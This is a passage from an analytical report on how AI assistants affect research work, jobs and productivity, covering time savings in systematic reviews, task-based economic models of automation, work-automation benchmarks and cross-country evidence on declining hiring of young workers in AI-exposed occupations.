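If the papers have 40 references each on average, 100 invented references is about one in every 1,900. The true number could be higher, since GPTZero counted only those it had confirmed. GPTZero sells the software that found them, and people made mistakes in references before language models existed. An invented reference shows that none of the authors opened that source, which is a reason to wonder what else they didn't check, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong. Both conferences treat such references as grounds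 for rejecting or retracting a paper.

Made-up references are among the easiest errors to catch, because software can look up every reference in a database before a paper is published. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer.

### Where the time goes

The best evidence that AI saves time in reviews is for extracting data from studies. In six ongoing reviews, Gartlehner and colleagues compared extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by a version of Anthropic's Claude and checked by a person. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study and was slightly more accurate (91% against 89%). Major errors were about equally common with both methods. Three smaller experiments measured working time with and without AI.

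| Experiment | Without AI | With AI, including human work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customised ChatGPT | 36 minutes per study | about 13.5 minutes | 63% |
| LEADS, a model for medical literature | 114 seconds per item | 83 seconds | 27% |
| Crossover trial on infectious diseases | 34.5 minutes per task | 27.5 minutes | about 23%, possibly chance |

The ChatGPT figures come from *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*. The model took 27 seconds and checking its output took a person 13 minutes, so a faster model would save almost no additional time. The LEADS figures, from *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, are based on only two researchers, who were also more accurate with AI. The results of the crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, did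 not rule out that AI made the work slightly slower.

A person can quickly check a number if the AI shows where in the paper it found it. Checking whether the AI left something out takes longer, because the checker has to read the whole paper. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, missing data were the most common error both with and without AI. In the two-year evaluation, AI also missed data more often than it got data wrong. It extracted 85% to 98% of the data it should have, and 98% to 100% of what it extracted was correct.

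Checking an answer's citations can take as long as writing the answer. In computer science, OpenScholar with the small model cited nearly ten papers per answer. At six minutes a paper, checking that each one supports its claim would take almost an hour, about as long as the experts took to write their answers. Most readers will check only the two or three claims they plan to use. That is sensible when exploring a subject, but riskier when drafting a treatment guideline.

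A research assistant can leave much of the first pass to AI, including finding some starting papers, drafting an overview and filling in a data table. This saves time when someone will check the table anyway. A person still needs to decide whether a borderline study meets the inclusion criteria and whether a flaw in its design matters. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects research on these tools, reports that general-purpose models have not done well enough to judge bias by themselves. According to its entry on efficiency, writing instructions and checking the output can cancel out the time saved.

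Librarians who help with systematic reviews are further from handing over their work. Their searches must miss as little as possible and be repeatable by someone else. In the studies the wiki collects, Elicit returned a higher proportion of relevant results than full review searches did, but it missed more of the relevant studies, and its results varied when the same search was repeated. Cochrane recommends that its authors follow 2026 guidance that allows such tools for getting a first sense of the literature, but not for the formal search.

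## When does automating tasks change a job?

The share of a job that AI can do is a poor guide to whether employers will need fewer people or pay them less. AI can fill in the data table of a systematic review, but a person still decides which studies the review should include. Klarna's AI assistant answers most customers, and the company's staff take the questions it can't handle.

### Displacement, savings and new tasks

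Economists often model production as a list of tasks, each of which employers give to people or machines, whichever costs less. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used this model to explain why technology can raise or lower demand for workers. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. It also makes production cheaper, so the company may cut its prices and sell more, or its owners and customers may have more to spend elsewhere. Both create work in the tasks that people still do. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with programming.

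Once a machine is cheap enough to take over a task, making it cheaper increases the savings without displacing anyone else from that task. If a company pays its staff $100 for a piece of work, a machine that does it for $95 replaces the same people as one that does it for $5, but saves $5 instead of $95. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), the economist Ben Jones therefore hopes that AI will be excellent at whatever it automates. He sees a danger in mediocre AI, such as a telephone assistant just good enough to replace the staff.

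Automation can take over tasks faster than new ones appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower growth in American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### What customers do when prices fall

Suppose a worker spends half their hours writing to customers, and AI lets them write twice as fast. Work that took 60 minutes now takes 45, with 15 for the writing and 30 for everything else, so each worker can produce a third more in the same hours. The company then needs fewer workers unless it can sell at least a third more.

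Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% cut in price raises sales by about 2%. If the price falls by 25%, in step with the working time, and the elasticity is ε, then

new employment / old employment = 0.75 × 0.75^(−ε) = 0.75^(1−ε).

Here 0.75 is the time each unit takes compared with before, and 0.75^(−ε) is the amount sold compared with before.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales, if the price falls 25% | Employment, if the price falls 25% | Employment, if the price falls 15% |
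|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% | −19% |
| 1 | +33% | no change | −12% |
| 2 | +78% | +33% | +4% |

The last column is probably more realistic for many companies. If wages make up 60% of costs, a 25% saving in working time lowers total costs by only 15%, before the company pays for the AI. Employment then stays level if the elasticity of demand is about 1.8. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit, it sells no more than before and needs a quarter fewer workers.

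In a 2023 study, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock counted a task as "exposed" to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Half the tasks in this example job are exposed in that sense. Imas reports in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the study found about 19% of American workers could have at least half their tasks affected. The table shows that employment in an equally exposed job could fall by a fifth or rise by a third, so such figures are not forecasts of job losses, though people often read them that way.

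Demand for answers to questions about lost bank cards is probably inelastic, while demand for software has been very elastic. Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that successive tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet employment in software engineering grew roughly 10,000-fold. A company also faces more elastic demand than its whole industry does, because it can take customers from its rivals. An early adopter of AI might therefore hire more people while employment in its industry falls.

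In the example, even an AI that wrote instantly could at most double each worker's output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Jones notes that in economics, his own field, a computer can run in a minute a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the field has not advanced in proportion because other parts of research are still slow.

### The tasks that AI leaves

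The tasks that remain after automation matter even more when one bad step can ruin the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer developed this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole job goes right about 90% of the time. If each step goes right 95% of the time, that falls to about 60%.

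Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI. In their model, which Imas explains step by step, the value of a worker's output is the quality of all n tasks multiplied together. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. With the day divided equally, every task has quality q. If a machine takes over k tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker can spend the whole day on the other n − k. Their quality rises to q × n/(n − k), and output increases if

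θ^k × (q × n/(n − k))^(n − k) > q^n.

If a job has two tasks, a machine that takes over one needs to be only a little more than half as good at it as the worker was, because the worker now has twice as long for the other. If a job has ten tasks, a machine that takes over nine must be at least 77% as good. The person doing the remaining task becomes more productive and may earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of exposure overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

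The assumption about time is generous, because a therapist who had two hours for each patient instead of one would probably not be twice as good. An employer may also prefer to give the therapist twice as many patients, in which case employment again depends on demand.

The protection also ends abruptly. A company that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to employ someone for the other 19, but if it automates the last task, it saves the whole salary. Imas therefore thinks companies will try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks, and worries more about truck drivers than management consultants. A commenter on the article expected workers in jobs with many tasks to become more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

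Narayanan points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for the work the machines couldn't do. But the number of American tellers later fell, as customers started banking on their phones and had less reason to visit a branch.

Workers may also lose tasks that they do better than AI. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyse work done in a sequence of steps. Suppose an AI reads a complaint, an employee decides on the refund and the AI writes the reply. The employee might be better at choosing the amount, but needs a few minutes to read the case first. For small refunds, the company may save money by letting the AI do all three steps. Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. Two jobs with the same number of automatable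 steps can therefore fare differently if those steps are adjacent in one and scattered in the other.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Whether pay rises or falls after automation depends partly on how much skill the remaining tasks require. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, two jobs in which computers took over much of the routine work. Accounting clerks lost mainly the easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that call for specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and it paid better. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as calculating prices, and were left with counting and stocking, which more people could do and which paid worse.

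| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by looking for rare, field-specific words in official descriptions of each job's tasks, then compared the descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Occupations that lost easy tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment relative to other occupations, and those that lost expert tasks tended to have the reverse. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

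There are other possible explanations for what happened to the two kinds of clerk. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because businesses needed a limited amount of bookkeeping. The growth of online shopping probably also created jobs for inventory clerks, regardless of how computers changed their tasks.

Conversational AI could raise or lower pay in customer service, depending on which tasks it automates. An assistant that deals with lost cards and late parcels leaves the harder calls to people, so a company may end up with fewer agents on better pay. A tool that shows new agents what an experienced one would say makes the job easier to enter, which tends to lower pay. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating expert tasks can raise productivity and still reduce wages for this reason. Experienced agents lose from this,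 but people who could not have got the job before may gain.

These predictions assume that the remaining tasks stay in the same job. A bank might instead send all the hard calls to its fraud investigators, who already know how to handle them, and it would then need no ordinary agents.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, estimated how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks, by value, were exposed to AI, and he expected companies to find it worthwhile for 23% of those. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of the affected tasks, and labour made up about 53% of their total cost. The result is

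0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.66% over the whole decade. This is a gain in total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper limit because the 27% saving came from early experiments on easy, well-defined tasks in writing and customer support, and he expects AI to save less on harder ones. Adjusting for this in the same paper, he puts the gain at no more than about 0.55%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu still gave that figure in June 2026 and expected companies to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term.

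Critics object most to what the formula omits. Acemoglu's paper describes four ways in which AI could raise productivity: replacing workers, helping them, improving work that machines already do, and creating new tasks. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* complains that Acemoglu more or less arbitrarily assumes that AI won't improve existing automation or create useful new tasks. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, criticises him for leaving out faster scientific progress. It is odd that Acemoglu left out new tasks, given how important they are in his own work with Restrepo, but nobody knows how to put a number on tasks that don't exist yet. The 0.66% is best understood as the gain from doing today's tasks more cheaply.

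The number also depends heavily on its inputs. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to pay for a system built for one purpose. A general language model can often do a new task when given some instructions and documents, so the share of tasks worth automating could be much higher. If that share were 50%, the gain would be 1.4%, or 2.9% if the saving on each task also doubled.

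In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a similar multiplication in a more elaborate model. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of tasks in the American economy and that people used it in about 10% of the cases where it could help, so AI was involved in only 1.4% of all work. Their scenarios for 2030 differ in how fast these shares grow and in how much AI raises productivity when people use it.

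| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those cases where people use it | Share of all work done with AI | Productivity gain where used | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 35% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 57% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 123% | +32% |

The modest scenario is only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios, and their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. In the table, AI is involved in 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, because it can affect 2.5 times as many tasks and people use it in three times the share of those cases. The gap between the scenarios therefore depends on both how capable AI becomes and how readily people adopt it.

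Economists disagree on whether larger gains are already visible. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, estimates that American productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and partly credits AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the productivity statistics.

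Acemoglu accepts that automation could bring huge productivity gains, but thinks they would require "something close to AGI". If he is right, conversational AI well short of human level may be useful and change some jobs without transforming the economy. The extreme scenario is consistent with his view, since an AI that did almost half of today's cognitive work might well be close to AGI.

### Single documents and whole projects

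Acemoglu had to rely on ratings of what AI might be able to do, but researchers have since tested it on samples of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests AI on individual pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached that standard in about 71%.

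*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets AI a harder test, using whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They took more than 6,000 hours, an average of about 25 hours each. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 passed on only 2.5% of the projects.

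The type of work explains some of the difference between 71% and 2.5%. Many of the freelance projects involve video, animation, architecture or 3D design, while GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. A low score on the freelance projects is therefore weak evidence about an AI's ability to advise a customer or summarise a paper.

Scores on the freelance projects have risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Even a 16% success rate could save a client money. If the AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, trying it first saves an average of about $95 per project, before the cost of running it and checking the result. But the client has to be able to recognise good work, and may need a professional to do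 that.

Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could automate a whole profession. An architect, for example, has to find out what the client wants, and clients often explain this a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi found that models did much worse when they received information this way.

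### If AI stopped improving

In 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI would automate white-collar work even if progress in AI research stalled. They thought existing training methods would be enough, given enough data on each job, and that collecting the data would be worthwhile because companies spend so much on office salaries. In this scenario, developers would still train models on new data, such as records of how accountants handle thousands of cases.

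Patel disagreed in an essay soon afterwards. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast and found that he couldn't teach them as he would teach an employee. People become valuable at work because they learn from their mistakes and pick up what a particular employer wants. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and writing notes for the next student. No notes would let a beginner play well. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

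A loss of nearly a quarter would still be enormous, so AI could change many jobs even if Patel is right. He and his guests disagree more about whether AI could replace most office staff.

The evidence from customer service gives each side some support. The tool in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seems to have passed on the best agents' methods to newer ones, so AI can learn some of what experienced staff know from records of their work. But the share of inquiries that Klarna's assistant handled did not rise in more than a year. One company's figures are not conclusive, but they are what we would expect if an assistant quickly took over the routine questions and then made little progress on the rest.

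Learning on the job also matters more in some jobs than others. An assistant on a night line for blocking bank cards needs almost none, and the bank can update every copy at once when its rules change. An office manager has to remember that one client hates telephone calls and another always pays late. Software can save these facts as notes, but only if someone or something recognises that they are worth saving.

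Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects. In his keynote, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. Coding agents mainly speed up the building, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work. Even if they made building instant, each engineer's output would rise by at most 50%, because someone would still have to find out what customers need and take responsibility for the finished product.

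Companies could reduce these other parts of the work too, but they would have to change who makes which decisions and who is responsible for them. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* likewise argues that large gains usually come when firms reorganise production around a new tool. The factories that Narayanan cites as a precedent were slow even to adopt electricity. In 1900, nearly two decades after Edison built his first generating stations, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

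AI may spread faster, since an office needs no new building to use it and new companies can organise around it from the start. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, a halt in AI progress would make little difference to most offices for several years, because they would still be working out how to use the AI they already had.

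## How much have jobs and productivity changed so far?

If offices need years to reorganise around AI, its effects on employment should still be modest or limited to particular groups of workers. Economists look for these effects by comparing occupations that AI could change a great deal with those it could hardly change, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Measuring exposure

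The comparison needs a score for each occupation. Many researchers use the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. One of their scores counts a task in full if a language model could halve the time it takes by itself, and as half a task if the model would need additional software:

exposure = (A + B/2) / N,

where A and B are the numbers of tasks of each kind and N is the number of tasks in the occupation. An occupation with 20 tasks, six of the first kind and eight of the second, scores (6 + 4) / 20 = 0.5.

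Researchers then compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations:

estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs.

If employment falls by 2% in exposed jobs and grows by 5% in the others, the estimated effect of AI is −7 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. That is a strong assumption, because exposed jobs are mostly office jobs and other changes affected office jobs in those years. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many people had started working from home.

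Researchers can allow for these changes by comparing occupations that differ in exposure to AI but are similarly sensitive to, say, interest rates. This works badly when there are few such occupations. For example, graduates don't make up more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of American occupations, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from whatever else happened to graduates.

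The scores also measure what AI could do, not whether anyone uses it. Some researchers therefore look at what people ask AI assistants to do, or survey workers and employers.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. It follows the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026.

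After November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 had one of the more exposed jobs and 43 had another job. By June 2026 there were about 51 in the exposed jobs and 47 in the others, or 98 altogether. So the gap of a fifth does not mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. A graduate who takes a warehouse job because no office will hire her lowers the first number and raises the second, and both changes widen the gap. A total of 98 is still a poor result, because employment grew in every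 older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40.

The young workers' gap came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Mass layoffs would have produced the opposite. Base pay changed little with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% in the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement.

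Customer service is one of the occupations exposed to AI in which young workers did worse than older ones. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that older workers' employment in customer service stayed fairly stable or kept growing.

The ADP sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in a large national survey, and that 2-point gap could be chance. The two sources differ most for education, health and public administration. Their results are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was over 20 points in both, so the result is more convincing for those industries than for the economy as a whole.

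### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The table shows how accounting for each one changes the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison allows for | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
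| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| How often job adverts offer remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies. But leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the gap, which also counts against the idea that it comes only from technology companies correcting their overhiring.

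The pandemic is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had undone that rise, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a good argument that a simple correction would have stopped there. But the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived that month. It averaged a little over 5 points a year before then and a little under 5 afterwards. Either AI started driving the decline just as the correction ended, or something else was contributing throughout.

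Remote work is one possible explanation for rising youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research that found it weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. A beginner who can't sit beside experienced colleagues may take longer to become useful. Using online profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, but it accounts for little of the effect in the payroll data. Among jobs that can't be done from home, young people also did worse in those exposed to AI, such as receptionist and bank teller, though tellers were already losing work to banking apps.

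Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, halving the estimate. Graduates whose studies the pandemic disrupted may be less prepared for work, and they tend to apply for exposed jobs. But AI itself may be why graduates are struggling, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. In occupations with few graduates, young people also did worse in the more exposed jobs, so poorer university schooling can't be the whole explanation. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a gain of 3.

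The best evidence that AI is a cause of the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its assistant Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people often handed over tasks, by about 10 points for each standard deviation in how often they did so. It did not clearly fall where people mostly worked with the AI. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but the occupations could still differ in other ways. For example, the tasks people hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad.

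### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them than similar firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this because the firms in ADP's records are anonymous. Humlum and Vestergaard could check it for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including customer support, law, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

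Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if not. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The effect falls to zero when each worker's earnings are compared before and after its release, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The same was true of hours worked. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no clear gain in earnings.

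Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, so employers' own use of AI does not seem to have caused it.

This is the strongest evidence against AI as the explanation, but it has three weaknesses. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. The comparison group also used AI, since 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had tried them at work. And if employers without AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer soon, the comparison would not show it. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because almost no non-users reported any effect on their earnings.

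American evidence points the other way. AI World describes a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who used CVs and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopting firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

The two studies may have found different results because they define adoption differently. A firm that hires specialists to build AI into its operations has made a larger commitment than one that lets staff use a chatbot. It may also be a firm that was already reorganising and would have hired fewer juniors anyway.

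### France, Canada and the Nordic countries

In October 2026, France's central bank published results similar to the American ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29. By March 2026, permanent hires had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

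Hiring can fall sharply while headcount barely changes if departures fall too. At these rates, a group of employers that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, a net loss of five. Some of the fall in departures may result from the fall in hiring, because new recruits are often the first to leave. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

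The exposed occupations recorded about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. If those 75,000 make up the whole 28% fall, about 20,000 of them would have been lost even if hiring had fallen only as much as in the least exposed jobs. Remote work could account for some of the rest. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate.

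In Canada the link with AI is weaker. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of jobs' exposure to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that hiring fell in jobs with little exposure as well as in more exposed ones. MoneySense summarizes the conclusion of a later Statistics Canada study in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

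The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI than before, while workers in those jobs were about as likely as other workers to lose or leave their jobs. This resembles the American pattern, but the bank measures the change from 2019, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

Swedish researchers attribute most of the fall in job adverts to the weak economy, but found that young people were losing ground in occupations exposed to AI while older workers gained (Örebro University, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, 2026). *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%, and that researchers who tried three methods found no evidence that AI made young workers especially vulnerable. If wider use of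 AI alone reduced youth hiring, Norway should be among the first countries where the effect appears.

Even without AI, a weak job market can hurt young people most, because people who have jobs can stay in them while school-leavers need an employer to hire them. That would explain why young people struggle in so many countries, but it would not easily explain why those in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than other young people in the United States, France and Sweden.

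### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoff announcements attract more attention than hiring figures, and several organisations count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. These counts can be too high or too low. A company whose sales are falling may blame AI for layoffs because it would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and a company that sells AI, such as Salesforce, can use its own cuts to advertise its products. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear bad publicity.

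Even an accurate count of AI layoffs would miss most of the effect if employers adjust mainly by not hiring, because they don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise. In a Gartner survey of customer service leaders, more than twice as many reported a hiring freeze as reported forced reductions. American employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so 10,000 AI layoffs a month would be well under 1% of the total.

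Official records and surveys of employers are better evidence. Almost 90% of the Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

### Adoption, time saved and productivity

By the start of 2026, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, according to Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 firms, *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises*. Most used general-purpose tools, mainly in administration, sales and other support work. The firms had seen only limited economic effects, chiefly in productivity.

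Whether a firm has adopted AI is a poor measure of how much its employees use it. In the Danish survey, 43% of employers encouraged chatbots and only about 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote them, only 7% of workers used one every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and trained staff, 28% used one daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

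Most Danish users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI, which created new work for about 8% of users whose employers didn't encourage chatbot use and about 17% of those whose employers did. Roughly a third of this new work was checking AI output or making sure its use complied with rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring their students' use of it.

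Workers may overestimate how much time they save, but even if they are right, the effect on national productivity could be hard to see. The 11 exposed occupations account for about 20% of hours worked in Denmark. Suppose a fifth of the people in them saved an hour of a 7.4-hour day and the rest saved nothing. That would save 2.7% of the hours in those occupations, or about 0.5% of all hours in Denmark, spread over several years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. This may be why economists such as Brynjolfsson and Slok can look at the same American statistics and disagree about whether AI has had any effect.

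Economic growth is also a poor measure of whether AI has made anyone's work faster, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI later proves useful. Insee, the French statistics office, reports in *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) that the AI boom in the United States first appeared as faster business investment in digital equipment and software, which raised growth more there than in France. Insee also found that employment in information technology was falling in both countries.

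### Has AI transformed work?

AI has changed daily work for many people in exposed occupations, who now use it to draft, search and check things. For most of them the change is probably still modest, judging by a survey in which few Danish workers used a chatbot every day. That survey is two years old, though, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

Hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has clearly fallen behind in the United States and France. AI is plausibly part of the cause, but the Danish and Norwegian results and the decline before ChatGPT make it unlikely to be the whole cause.

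None of the national studies found a large fall in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even if AI caused all of a 19% shortfall among them, total employment would be less than 2% lower. The effect could grow as smaller groups of recruits become smaller groups of experienced workers, unless employers start hiring again.

Faster growth is the least established change. French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderate fall in employment, but they don't expect to cut their prices much. If they are right, customers will have little reason to buy more, and higher sales are the main way cheaper production protects jobs.

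## Did useful assistants arrive before general AI, and were they narrow?

The claim that useful assistants arrive well before human-level AI is partly a forecast, and some of researchers' forecasts are now old enough to check. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). As a group, the researchers gave AI an even chance of matching human phone banking operators within 8.2 years and of giving good answers to questions with no definite answer within 10. They gave an even chance of AI proving publishable mathematical theorems within 43.4 years and of high-level machine intelligence, when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, within 45. On these figures, useful conversation would come at least 35 years before general AI.

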